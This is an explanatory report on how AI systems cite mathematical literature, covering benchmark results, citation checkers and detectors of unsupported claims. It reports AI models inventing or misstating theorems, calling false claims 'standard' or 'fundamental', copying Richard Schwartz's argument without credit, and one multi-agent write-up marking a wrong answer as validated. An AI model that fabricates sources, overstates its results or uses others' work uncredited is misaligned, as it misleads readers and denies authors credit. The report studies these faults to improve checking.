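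Some errors are harder to see. Problem 5 is to determine whether a certain random process can have more than one invariant distribution, meaning a distribution that stays the same as the process runs. ChatGPT's proof needed a continuity property at every starting point, which ChatGPT called the "key point" of its solution. It cited a result that gives the property at almost every point, meaning that the property can fail on a set of probability zero, but it left out the word "almost" when stating the result. Those exceptions were the hard part of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues comment that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error.

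ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 8 cites the literature for a fact that does not appear there. The referees think the fact is probably true, but after spending a lot of time working out how one might prove it, they agreed that a proof would take substantial work. They also debated whether to reject the solution or request major revisions.

In Problem 2, ChatGPT cited the wrong source for a construction, but the referees did not lower the rating because an author could easily fix the reference. The problem concerns Möbius bands, the loops made by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends. ChatGPT needed a way to place such a band in space smoothly, without stretching it, and credited the construction to Michael Sadowsky. Sadowsky's band has a tangent plane that varies continuously, but its curvature can jump, so it isn't smooth in the sense the proof claimed. Benjamin Halpern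 and Charles Weaver gave the first smooth construction in 1977.

### Missing attribution

Problem 2 also produced the clearest cases of uncredited work. In 2025, Richard Schwartz published a proof that a strip of paper one unit wide must be more than √3 (about 1.73) units long to form a smooth Möbius band, a question mathematicians had worked on for almost 50 years. For First Proof, he asked for a similar result about surfaces made of flat triangles, where the map from the strip into space shortens some edges and lengthens others. He phrased the problem so that a model couldn't just quote his theorem and would have to either find its own proof or recognize that his paper was relevant and translate the argument.

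Three of the four systems translated Schwartz's argument without giving him proper credit. ProofCouncil followed parts of his paper line by line. It used his terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and his labels B, T, D and H, but never cited the paper. The UCLA harness reproduced the argument with the same four labels and listed older works by Sadowsky and Wunderlich in its bibliography, but not Schwartz's. One referee, evidently Schwartz, wrote that since the others were there, "it is pretty shocking that mine is not." ChatGPT cited Schwartz's paper only as background for the second half of its proof, although the first half follows the paper closely.

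All three solutions passed because the mathematics was sound. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a human who submitted such a solution would have faced a plagiarism charge. Momus, the fourth system, cited Schwartz's theorem openly but misapplied it to maps that do not meet its conditions.

A referee can call a citation missing without proof that the model knew the paper, because an author who rediscovers a published argument should still cite it. But a charge of plagiarism implies that the argument came from the paper, and the evidence for that varies from case to case.

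In Problem 2, there is strong evidence that the proof drew on work it didn't cite. Two people could plausibly find the same geometric argument, but they are unlikely to choose the same four letters and invent the same terms. The evidence is weaker in Problem 1, which is about computability. The referees criticized the UCLA harness and ChatGPT for not citing a paper by Turetsky and related work that uses similar arguments. One referee thought it "reasonably likely" that the system knew Turetsky's paper, partly because its title shares keywords with the problem, but made the criticism conditional on the system having known the work. In Problem 5, three of the solutions proved a known fact about an invariant distribution without citing it. They used standard methods, so they may not have drawn on any particular paper.

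The organizers published the systems' logs, which could help identify the source of an argument in some cases. If a harness is recorded downloading Schwartz's paper before writing its proof, the source is clear. Without such a record, the model may still have learned the argument in training, which the logs don't cover.

### Why citation checks did not prevent these faults

Abouzaid and colleagues report "a lot of failures" with citations even though the harnesses tried to check them. Judging by the flags, the checks may have helped with one kind of fault but not the other. ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness both rely mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, the model behind ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, so it is natural to compare the three systems.

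| System | Solutions with an incorrect citation | Solutions with a missing citation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one prompt | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| ProofCouncil | 2 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The harnesses had fewer incorrect citations than the model alone, but no fewer missing ones. The numbers are small, and the harnesses differ from the single prompt in many ways besides citation checking. Across all the problems, ProofCouncil cost 27 times as much as ChatGPT and the UCLA harness cost 41 times as much, but some of that money went to more attempts at the mathematics. The prompt for ChatGPT also asked for "either complete proofs or careful citations" for every intermediate statement, which might encourage a model to cite something when it can't prove a step.

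Still, one would expect this pattern, because such checks compare each listed reference with its source. They can catch a theorem that the source does not contain, at least if the checker can read the paper and compare the statements step by step, but they can't catch the omission of Schwartz's paper from the UCLA bibliography.

ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 9 lists the right references but never cites them in the text, and it describes some results from recent papers as "standard". A reader therefore could not tell which steps came from which paper, and a program that checked only the reference list would miss the problem.

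To find a missing attribution, a checker has to search the literature for earlier versions of the ideas in the proof, as Kolda did. This is much harder to automate. A proof may contain dozens of steps, most of which are common knowledge and need no citation, so the checker must first decide which steps might need one, then recognize the same ideas in papers that may use different notation. The referees of Problem 2 could do this quickly because they knew Schwartz's paper, and one of them had apparently written it.

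Checks on the listed citations can fail too. In Problem 8, ProofCouncil falsely cited a paper that proves only a special case of the claim. A checking program could easily approve the citation after finding that closely related theorem, because it would have to follow the mathematics to see that the proof needs the general case. A harness that uses the same model to write and to check may also repeat the model's mistakes, such as treating the two lemmas in Problem 3 as well known.

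Having experts check the proofs is slow. Harvard FAS quotes Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organizers, as saying that a main finding of the second batch was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

### The third batch

First Proof published the results of its third batch on October 14, 2026. Its *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five systems: GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, a newer version of ProofCouncil, a harness called MerLean, Anthropic's harness Siege, and Humanize, which runs on the open-weight model Kimi K3. The systems worked on ten new problems with solutions of up to twelve pages. About thirty referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, whereas in June a single rating covered all three.

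The correctness scores run from −1 to 1, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), which tested another system on the same problems. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey co-written by developers of the UCLA harness, explains that a wrong solution could lose points, while a blank or openly partial one scored zero. A solution passed if its referees gave it an average of at least 0.5.

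The scoring resembles the penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks. Siege left five problems blank, and its answers to three of the other five passed. Such a penalty should also discourage a model from inventing a theorem to fill a gap in a proof, though nobody has tested that effect separately.

First Proof (2026) reports that leading models now cite the literature "substantially better than before". It also reports that ProofCouncil solved nine problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four and Humanize none.

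| System | Correct solutions | Solutions with adequate citations |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

At least three of GPT-6 Astra's seven correct solutions must therefore have had inadequate citations, as must at least two of ProofCouncil's nine. Both systems had web search, so being able to look for earlier work did not ensure that they credited it. First Proof defines attribution as whether a solution credits the existing work it relies on, so the attribution score mainly measures missing credit. Citing a false or nonexistent theorem would normally lower the correctness score as well.

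ProofCouncil uses GPT-6 Astra as one of its base models, so the difference of three problems suggests that a harness can improve citations as well as proofs. In June, the harnesses showed no such advantage in missing citations. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra's.

The change since June is harder to measure. In June, referees flagged eight of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten solutions and six of ProofCouncil's nine. In October, six of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solutions and three of ProofCouncil's were inadequate. But a single misplaced reference could be enough for a flag in June, whereas the October figures come from scores averaged over two or three referees. Jiang and colleagues advise against pooling the two batches because both the problems and the scoring changed. Each batch had only ten problems, so the choice of problems could account for much of the apparent improvement.

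## If the source is real, does it contain the cited theorem?

When a cited paper is real, a checker still has to find the theorem in it, compare the statement with the citation and confirm that the theorem applies. AI programs can now compare a statement with its source fairly well, but they are less reliable at deciding whether the theorem's conditions hold in the new proof.

Outside mathematics, models also often cite real sources that don't support their claims. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which about 30% of the individual statements by GPT-4o with web search had no support in the sources it cited. It also cites van Dort and Heuss, who looked inside a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that whether the model attaches a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited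 passage, so a neatly formatted citation is no evidence that the model used the source.

### Why the statement is hard to find

A theorem's number can differ between versions of a paper. Mathematicians often post a preprint and revise it for a journal, and a lemma added during revision shifts the numbers after it. A checker who looks up Theorem 4.2 in the wrong version may find a different result there and conclude that the citation is false. Models also get theorem numbers wrong. *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (Alexander, Leonen et al., 2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, when asked to find particular theorems, both sometimes returned the right result with the wrong number.

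The statement may also be hard to interpret once the checker has found it. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, translated the main results of 50 papers from a leading journal into the language of the proof assistant Lean. They were surprised by how much the papers left unstated. For example, papers don't always specify whether a "solution" of a differential equation is a smooth function that satisfies the equation at every point or one of several weaker objects. Some authors also assume, without saying so, that a set is measurable (has a well-defined size). The checker therefore can't always tell from the wording alone whether two papers state the same theorem.

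A source can establish a cited result without stating it separately. The result may be a special case of a published theorem, or an inequality halfway through the proof of something else. A search for a numbered theorem will miss the inequality.

Often the checker can't get the text of the cited paper. In *Re²Math*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a test from 200 citations to journal papers, all taken from published proofs. For 126 of the 200, every run of their software failed to obtain a usable text of the cited paper. Paywalls may have caused some of these failures, but the software could also have failed to identify the right record or parse the file.

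### The five checks in QED

QED, An and colleagues' system for writing and checking proofs, gives its verifier only the problem and the finished proof, not the prover's reasoning or failed attempts.

The prover must cite every outside result in a fixed format. In the version An and colleagues documented in April 2026, a citation has eight fields: the type of result, a label, the title, the authors, a web address, a locator that shows the verifier where to look, the exact statement, and how the proof uses it. In their June paper, the prover must also show that all the conditions of the cited result hold.

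The format gives the verifier a precise statement to compare with the source. When An and colleagues removed the format, the prover cited results without stating them precisely. In some attempts it misstated a theorem, which made the application invalid. In others it applied the theorem correctly but gave too little detail for an expert to check the application easily.

The verifier then makes its five checks on each citation.

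| Check | What it catches | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The web address works | An invented or dead link | A working link to an unrelated paper |
| The title and authors match | A fabricated or misremembered source | A real paper without the theorem |
| The statement is at the stated place | An invented theorem credited to a real paper, or a wrong number | A real theorem that the prover has misquoted |
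| The wording is the same | A missing condition or a stronger conclusion | An accurate quotation of a theorem that does not apply |
| The proof meets all the conditions | A theorem used outside its range | A condition that the source itself leaves out |

The location check would catch the "Quoted Theorem" that ChatGPT invented in First Proof's June test, and the wording check would catch that ChatGPT left "almost" out of another theorem. If a proof accurately quotes a special case but needs the general claim, only the check on conditions would catch the mismatch.

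A paywalled paper can pass the first two checks because the publisher's public page confirms its title and authors, but the verifier can't check the theorem without access to the full text. The address check, if applied literally, also rejects citations to old books and theses that were never put online, even if every university library has a copy.

QED checks conditions in a second place. The prover has to set out the proof as a tree of subgoals and include the conditions of every cited theorem as separate subgoals, so an unproved condition shows up as a gap in the tree. The verifier starts its line-by-line reading only if the citations, the tree and the other structural checks all pass. If any of them fails, the prover gets the report and tries again.

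### A real theorem with a missing condition

A theorem by the number theorist Manjul Bhargava shows how a false claim can get through all five checks. It concerns polynomials

xⁿ + a₁xⁿ⁻¹ + … + aₙ

whose coefficients a₁ to aₙ are whole numbers between −H and H. Every polynomial has a Galois group, which describes the symmetries among its roots. For most polynomials this is the largest group possible, called Sₙ, which contains every rearrangement of the n roots. Eₙ(H) is the number of exceptions. In 1936 Bartel van der Waerden conjectured an upper limit on this number, and Bhargava (2021), in *Galois groups of random integer polynomials and van der Waerden's Conjecture*, proved it as Theorem 1:

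Eₙ(H) = O(Hⁿ⁻¹).

The notation means that, for each degree n, the number of exceptions is at most some constant times Hⁿ⁻¹, however large H becomes. Suppose a model is proving something about polynomials of every degree from 2 upward and cites this theorem for all of them.

The address works, but the title needs careful checking because Bhargava wrote two papers on the subject. The other is an expository article, *A proof of van der Waerden's Conjecture on random Galois groups* (2024), which also has a Theorem 1 with exactly the same wording. *Galois groups of twisted reciprocal polynomials* (2026) lists the journal version of the expository article as 2023 and that of the full paper as 2025. The preprint of the full paper came out before either version of the article, but its journal version came out after both. A model could easily combine the title of one with the year of the other. That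 would be a misremembered source, although either paper would lead the reader to the theorem.

The citation passes the location check because Theorem 1 appears where cited. It also passes the wording check if the model has copied the line above. Next, the verifier has to confirm that the proof meets the theorem's conditions. The citation passes this check too, because the printed theorem has no condition on n and the sentence before it says that the paper establishes the conjecture "for all degrees n".

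But the theorem is false for n = 2. A quadratic polynomial has Galois group S₂ unless it factors, so E₂(H) counts the polynomials x² + bx + c that factor. If the theorem held for n = 2, there would be at most a constant times H of them.

It is easy to find more than that. Choose positive whole numbers r and s whose product is at most H, and take the polynomial with roots r and −s:

(x − r)(x + s) = x² + (s − r)x − rs.

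Both coefficients lie between −H and H, and different choices of r and s give different polynomials. For each r there are about H/r choices of s. Adding these up for r = 1, 2, …, H gives roughly

H(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/H) ≈ H ln H.

Since ln H grows without limit, this eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of H. The total number of quadratics that factor, including those with a zero root or two roots of the same sign, is 76 for H = 10 (7.6 times H), 1,173 for H = 100 (11.7 times H) and 16,168 for H = 1,000 (16.2 times H).

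Browning and colleagues point out that the theorem is missing the condition n ≥ 3. The wording check would have caught this if the model had dropped the condition, but the paper itself leaves it out, so someone has to test the theorem at n = 2.

A specialist would supply a missing assumption without thinking, which is probably why such omissions survive in print. Browning and colleagues found slips in the published statements of 9 of the 50 papers they examined, and in 7 of those the missing assumptions made the theorem false as printed. Most of the slips were trivial. For example, one theorem needs a set to be non-empty, and another fails when a parameter equals 1. The 50 papers were mostly those whose results were easiest to state in Lean, so the rate may differ in the rest of the journal. None of the slips casts doubt on the intended results, but a program that applies theorems exactly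 as printed could use one of the false statements to prove something false.

### Does verbatim matching reject honest restatements?

Taken literally, QED's wording check rejects accurate restatements of a theorem. It would fail a prover that correctly cited Bhargava's theorem "for n ≥ 3" and pass one that copied the false version. It would also reject a theorem translated from Russian or rewritten in the notation of the new proof.

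Lyu and colleagues use a looser rule in their test. A statement counts as supported if the source contains it word for word or in a mathematically faithful restatement. This is closer to how mathematicians cite, but the checker has to decide which restatements are faithful.

Even experts find it hard to restate a theorem accurately. Browning and colleagues wrote their 50 Lean statements by hand and reviewed each one in depth. When they then checked the statements with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, they found mistakes in 11 of them. Lean requires much more precision than English, so restatements in ordinary mathematical prose may be wrong less often. But Browning and colleagues were experienced at the task and were trying to stay as close to the originals as possible.

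QED's format can avoid much of the problem because it puts the exact statement and its use in separate fields. The prover can quote the source in the first field and explain in the second how the version it needs follows from the quotation. The verifier compares the quotation with the source and checks the mathematics in the explanation. For the Bhargava citation, a prover could quote Theorem 1 as printed and state that it uses the result only for n ≥ 3.

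This doesn't help with results that have no statement to copy, such as an inequality halfway through someone else's proof. The prover would have to write out the argument, which takes more work but saves the reader from searching for it.

The paper doesn't show how often the strict rule rejects good citations. The verifier rejected 197 of 214 candidate proofs. An and colleagues report expert verdicts on the accepted proofs but don't say how many of the rejected ones were sound.

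### How strong is the evidence for QED?

An and colleagues found a "high percentage" of faulty citations in unchecked proofs but give no figure, so there is no baseline for measuring an improvement. They also don't report the share of faulty citations with the checks switched on.

An and colleagues tested the system with individual parts removed, but only on two problems in probability theory. They say that testing every variant on every problem would have asked too much of the experts who had volunteered to read the proofs. As a baseline, they gave each problem to GPT-5.5 Pro five times, and none of the ten attempts produced a complete proof. Removing parts of the system exposed faults that the checks are meant to prevent, but two problems are too few to estimate how many of these faults the checks prevent. The researchers call the tests diagnostic and don't claim a success rate.

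The strongest result concerns whole proofs. The verifier, running on GPT-5.5, accepted 17 of the 214 candidates, and the experts who had contributed the problems agreed that all 17 were correct. If a share q of the proofs that the verifier accepts are wrong, and the cases are independent, then the chance that 17 in a row are right is

(1 − q)¹⁷.

This falls to 5% when q is about 16%, so at 95% confidence, up to about one in six accepted proofs could be wrong.

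The cases are probably not independent, which weakens the evidence. An appendix lists 16 runs behind the five projects that QED solved, and 12 of those runs belong to one project on equations for fluids. Proofs within a project share definitions and methods, and the same expert judged them. If all the proofs in a project were right or wrong together, the 17 acceptances would count as at most five independent cases, and the upper limit would be at least 45%.

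The 17 acceptances are also weak evidence about the citation checks themselves, because an expert can accept a proof that cites the wrong theorem number, and a proof can fail for reasons unrelated to its citations.

Other AI reviewers have passed proofs with serious errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an attempt to prove a conjecture by Joel Kamnitzer. GPT-6 Pro wrote the first proof and OpenAI's Codex reviewed it, but OSVerify, a separate AI checker, then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that invalidated it. QED's verifier also ran on Codex, though with an older model and much more detailed instructions, so this case is a reason not to assume that QED's perfect record will hold on new problems.

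### Searching for a theorem instead of a paper

When a theorem isn't at the cited location, the checker needs to find out whether it is elsewhere. Ordinary search engines look for papers, and a minor lemma on page 40 seldom appears in a paper's title or abstract. Several groups have therefore built search engines for individual theorems.

Alexander and colleagues collected 9.2 million theorems, lemmas and similar statements, nearly all from arXiv, and built a search engine for them. A language model briefly described each one in plain English. Another model turned each description into a vector, a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar vectors. The engine also turns the user's query into a vector and returns the theorems with the nearest vectors. With one small model, it found the right theorem for 25.2% of queries when it used the descriptions, compared with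 9.0% when it used the original formulas.

To test the engine, three mathematicians wrote 111 descriptions of theorems from memory, without looking at the collection. The table shows how often each tool had the right answer among its first 20 results.

| Tool | Right theorem | Right paper |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem search | 45.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.0% | – |
| ChatGPT 5.2 with search | 19.8% | – |
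| Google Search | – | 37.8% |

The theorem search is the best of these, but it still misses more than half of the theorems, even though all 111 were in its collection. A failed search is therefore only weak evidence that a theorem doesn't exist. If 20% of the theorems a model cites don't exist, and a search has a 45% chance of finding a real one, then by the formula for unlocatable sources a failed search raises the probability that the theorem doesn't exist only from 20% to 31%. A checker might do somewhat better than the mathematicians, because the citation may supply a full statement to search for.

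Because the collection comes almost entirely from arXiv, it has little from before the 1990s. *Matlas* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers older work, with 8.07 million statements from 1,900 textbooks and 435,000 refereed papers published between 1826 and 2025. It also records which definitions and earlier results each statement depends on and writes them into the statement. A checker can then read the theorem without working through the preceding pages, though an error in this rewriting would change the theorem.

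These engines are better at finding candidates than at comparing them. Alexander and colleagues told the model to describe each theorem's main result and avoid symbols, so a description could easily omit a condition such as n ≥ 3. Their engine displays the original statement next to the description, and the original is the text to compare with the citation.

### Can a model judge whether a source supports a claim?

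Lyu and colleagues provide the most direct test in mathematics. Each of their 200 cases is a published proof cut off just before the author cites an outside result. The model being tested writes one search query, sees up to 20 results, opens one source and extracts a theorem to fill the gap. A separate model then judges whether the source contains the theorem and whether the theorem is enough for the proof.

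| Model | Source contains the theorem | Theorem also fits the proof | Fits the proof when given the author's source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.0% | 7.0% | 12.7% |
| Grok 4 | 41.5% | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 24.0% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29.0% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.0% | 2.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 17.0% | 1.0% | 2.7% |

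Across the seven models, the sources contained 345 of the extracted theorems, all of which would have passed a check that only looked for the theorem in the source. Only 45 of them (13%) fitted the proof. Many of the others were true theorems on a related subject, but they concerned the wrong objects, needed conditions that the proof did not meet, or had too weak a conclusion.

Newer models have since replaced these seven, and the test allowed only one query and one source per case. Searching wasn't the only difficulty, though. In the 67 to 74 cases per model where the software could supply the paper that the original author had cited (last column), the best model found a suitable theorem in only 9 of 71.

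Judging a theorem someone else has chosen may be easier than finding one. Lyu and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with those of one human annotator on 156 answers. The judge and the annotator agreed every time on whether the source contained the theorem, and 98.1% of the time on whether the theorem fitted the proof. In the three disagreements, the judge had accepted a theorem that did not fit.

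These figures probably overstate the judge's reliability. The annotator was confirming assessments that an assistant had prepared, and so was less likely to disagree than on a fresh reading. The judge also had a correct theorem to compare with each answer, whereas a checker of a new proof must work out from the proof what the theorem needs to state.

Human experts and models agree less often on reports written by AI research tools. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers read claims from such reports alongside excerpts from the cited sources. Their verdicts matched the model's 75% of the time on whether a citation supported its claim, and 69% of the time on whether the sources supported every part of the claim. Excluding one tool, whose claims the researchers had often found confusing, raised agreement to 81% and 75%. Unclear claims are therefore harder to check, which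 is another reason to make the prover state exactly what it is citing.

Agreement was higher on medical claims backed by word-for-word quotations. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On 70 cases, a model agreed with two human annotators about as closely (0.86 and 0.81) as they agreed with each other (0.85). The sample is small, and both annotators co-wrote the paper. In mathematics, a checker who has the quotation must still compare the theorem's conditions with the proof.

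A checker also has to match each claim with the right reference before it can judge whether the reference supports the claim. *RefVerifier* (2026), a program that does this for whole manuscripts, matched 86% of claims correctly. Its median running time was about 11 minutes per paper, which is fast enough that a journal could run it on every submission. If it matches a claim with the wrong paper, even a correct verdict on that paper doesn't show whether the right one supports the claim.

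A source on the right subject can still contradict the claim it is cited for. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, with a link to a calculus textbook. The citation passes a test of relevance because the textbook covers Taylor series, but the textbook defines them as infinite sums.

High overall agreement between automatic verifiers can hide poor performance on unsupported citations. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) ran three verifiers on the same 300 citations. Two of them, AttrScore and GPT-4o, gave the same verdict on 92.3%. But both accepted nearly every citation, so they would have agreed on most of them even if their objections had been unrelated. The published percentages imply that AttrScore flagged 13 citations as unsupported and GPT-4o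 flagged 20, with only 5 in common. Each of the 23 citations that only one of the two flagged is either a false alarm or an error the other missed, and someone has to read the sources to find out which.

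## Can a claimed result be checked when no source for it can be located?

A claimed result can often be checked without a source, but the checker has to do mathematics instead of searching catalogues. The hardest case is a claim that the argument depends on, when nobody can find its source or the model introduces it only with the words "it is well known". The checker can still write the claim out precisely and try to prove or refute it, though it may stay undecided.

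If someone proves the claimed result, an argument that cites it can rely on it, and the missing source matters only for credit. If someone refutes the result, the argument fails, although its conclusion may still be true. If the result is neither proved nor refuted, the argument shows only that the result implies the conclusion.

### Settling the claim directly

A refutation can be quick because one counterexample is enough. The comments that Abouzaid and colleagues published on First Proof's February questions include several counterexamples. Two AI answers to a question by Shmuel Weinberger relied on the same false lemma about the Lefschetz number, which topologists calculate to find out whether a map leaves any point in place. A nonzero value is supposed to guarantee such a point. Weinberger's counterexample is the map that slides an infinite line along itself. It moves every point, but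 its Lefschetz number, as the answers define it, is −1.

The AI proofs used only two properties of the spaces in the question. Weinberger also showed that no argument from those two properties alone can work, whatever lemma the model adds. A paper by Fowler provides examples that have both properties, but the AI proofs would imply that these examples cannot exist.

Another quick test is to try the simplest case. On Paul Nelson's question, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro had to show that a certain integral is not zero. Its approach was to make the integrand constant, and it relied on a "standard Howe-vector existence result" to do so. Nelson looked at the case n = 1, where the integrand usually varies, so the approach could not work. He then searched the proof for the first claim that was too strong and found that the supposed standard result is never true.

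Proving a claim can take much longer. In First Proof's June test, for example, the referees rejected ProofCouncil's solution while its unsupported claim about matroids was still undecided. ChatGPT's invented "Quoted Theorem" in that test was essentially equivalent to the problem ChatGPT had been given, so checking the theorem would have meant solving the problem.

A published theorem that is stronger than the claim confirms it, but only if the assumptions match. Finding the claim in a reference work isn't enough. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* points out that an entry in MathWorld, an online encyclopedia, doesn't show how thoroughly anyone has checked the proof.

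### Folklore results

Mathematicians also leave out sources, often for good reason. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, William Thurston writes that every field has theorems its members generally know, accept and refer to without proof. He also recalls published theorems that specialists knew to be false. An outsider who trusts only published work can therefore reject a true claim or accept a false one.

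The phi-four measure in three dimensions (Φ⁴₃) is a good example because specialists knew a fact about it before anyone published a full proof. The measure is a probability distribution over random fields, which are roughly functions that fluctuate from point to point. It describes one of the few interacting quantum fields that mathematicians can construct rigorously. The Gaussian free field is the corresponding distribution without the interaction.

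Two distributions are equivalent if exactly the same events have probability zero under both. They are mutually singular if some event is certain under one and has probability zero under the other. For example, imagine tossing two coins forever, one fair and one that lands heads 51% of the time. The event "half of all tosses are heads in the long run" is certain for the fair coin and has probability zero for the other, so the two distributions are mutually singular even though the coins are nearly the same.

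Φ⁴₃ and the Gaussian free field are mutually singular. Barashkov and Gubinelli (2020), in *The Φ⁴₃ measure via Girsanov's theorem*, say this seems to be "part of the folklore", but the only rigorous proof they could find in print was for a related object, the field at a single moment in time. The mathematician Martin Hairer had shown them an unpublished proof at a conference in 2019. They wrote out the details so that others would have something to cite, and said their proof was not essentially new. *Singularity of solutions to singular SPDEs* (2024) later proved the same fact by a different method.

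Someone who relied on this fact in 2019 would have been right but had almost nothing to cite. A checker who took the failed search as a sign that the claim was made up would have wrongly rejected it.

### A false claim presented as a fundamental result

AI models have asserted the opposite of this folklore result. Hairer's question for First Proof asks whether Φ⁴₃ stays equivalent to itself if one adds the same smooth function to every field. The answer is no, because the original and shifted measures are mutually singular. Some models answered yes, with this argument:

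1. Φ⁴₃ is equivalent to the Gaussian free field.
2. The Gaussian free field is equivalent to its own shift, by a real result called the Cameron–Martin theorem.
3. Shifting both measures in step 1 shows that the shifted Φ⁴₃ is equivalent to the shifted free field, and so to Φ⁴₃ itself.

Only step 1 is wrong. It would be true in two dimensions, which may be why it sounds like background knowledge, but it is false in three.

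Refuting step 1 doesn't answer Hairer's question, though. Hairer explains that, if one allows fractional dimensions, equivalence with the free field fails at dimension 8/3, while equivalence with the shifted measure fails only at dimension 3. Between those two values, step 1 would be false but the models' conclusion would still be true. In three dimensions both are false, but showing that the conclusion is false requires a separate proof.

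Banerjee and Bhattacharjee found step 1 in one of their eight Gemini 2.5 Flash proofs, where the model calls it "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". Three of the proofs are on Hairer's question, two on Nelson's and three on Andrew Blumberg's. None of the eight is correct. None contained a confirmed fabricated citation, but a reading by hand found that every proof relies on at least one unjustified claim.

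Another proof on Hairer's question calls it "a standard result" that, under the free field, one can average the cube of the field against any smooth function and get a finite random number. Hairer's solution contains what a checker needs to refute this. The correlation between the cube's values at two points a distance r apart would grow like 1/r³ as r shrinks. Adding this up over a small ball of radius R in three dimensions gives a multiple of

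∫₀ᴿ (1/r³) · 4πr² dr = 4π ∫₀ᴿ dr/r,

which is infinite. The claim is therefore false, and a checker can establish this without knowing where the model got it.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also built a detector for such claims. It first flags sentences in the proof that contain phrases such as "fundamental result", "well-known" and "clearly". A small language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then reads each flagged sentence with about 300 characters of context. It confirms the flag if the sentence makes a non-trivial claim that the argument needs and gives neither a proof nor a citation.

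The search found six sentences. The model confirmed five, and a software error prevented a verdict on the sixth. The reading by hand agreed with all five verdicts, but the five sentences came from only four of the eight proofs. In the other four proofs, the faulty step had no telltale phrase. For example, one proof on Nelson's question used a real theorem about an integral but ignored an extra factor, or twist, that the question had added to the integral. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee estimate that a second pass comparing each named theorem's conditions with the proof would have caught three of these four. QED's fifth check makes the same comparison.

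The detector's five flags were all correct, but that is weak evidence that its flags are reliable. With so few, the true share of correct flags could be as low as 55% at 95% confidence. All eight proofs in the test were faulty, so the test doesn't show how often the detector would flag a sound proof. The detector could flag sound proofs often, since the phrases it searches for are common in good papers.

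All eight proofs were faulty, but that doesn't establish a general failure rate either. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee chose the three questions because models had already failed on them in these ways, only one person read the proofs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was weaker than the leading models even then. They suggest that stronger models may more often invent a specific lemma where a weaker one just calls a claim standard, but eight proofs are too few to tell.

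A more elaborate system made the same mistake about Φ⁴₃. *A First Proof Sprint* (Corneli, 2026) describes a project in which several copies of Claude wrote proofs for all ten questions and OpenAI's Codex criticized them. The write-up gives the answer to Hairer's question as yes and marks the problem as closed and validated. It credits the false step to Barashkov and Gubinelli, who proved the opposite.

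Elsewhere, the same write-up makes clear that its answer to a question about graphs depends on two unproved lemmas and that its answer to Nelson's question depends on a cited theorem. But the programs could label only the assumptions they detected, and they didn't detect the one they made in answering Hairer's question.

### How a formal proof exposes an assumption

A proof assistant such as Lean catches unsupported claims automatically. Someone who considers a result well known still has to prove it, find it in a library, or state it as an assumption. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) says formal proofs are easy to check because every step has exactly one meaning and every lemma states its premises and conclusion explicitly.

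Suppose a model argues that there is a prime number larger than any given number N, because "it is well known that n² + n + 41 is always prime". If nobody can find a source, the author can make the claim an explicit hypothesis:

```
theorem larger_prime
    (h : ∀ n : ℕ, Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41)) (N : ℕ) :
    ∃ p : ℕ, N < p ∧ Nat.Prime p
```

The second line assumes, under the name h, that n² + n + 41 is prime for every natural number n. The last line is the conclusion, that some prime p is larger than N. The proof takes p = N² + N + 41, which is larger than N and, by h, prime. Lean will accept this proof, but the resulting theorem is conditional on h.

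Lean's approval doesn't establish that h is true. Testing h from n = 0 to n = 39 gives forty primes in a row, but at n = 40 the value is 1,681, which is 41 × 41. So h is false, and the conditional theorem is correct but useless. Its conclusion is still true, as Euclid proved by another argument.

The author could also partly hide the assumption by declaring h as an axiom earlier in the file, so that it no longer appears in the theorem. A reader can still find it, but has to ask Lean to list the axioms behind the theorem. This check matters because a false axiom can be used to prove anything. Here, h implies that 1,681 is prime, which contradicts the fact that 1,681 = 41 × 41, and any statement follows from a contradiction. *MathlibLemma* (2026), a system that looks for useful lemmas missing from Lean's library, therefore screens its proofs for such bypasses as well as running them through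 Lean.

*MathlibLemma* calls its task "folklore mining". It starts from an existing library file, proposes intermediate results that the library lacks, translates them into Lean and tries to prove them. A lemma proved this way no longer needs a source, since anyone can rerun the proof.

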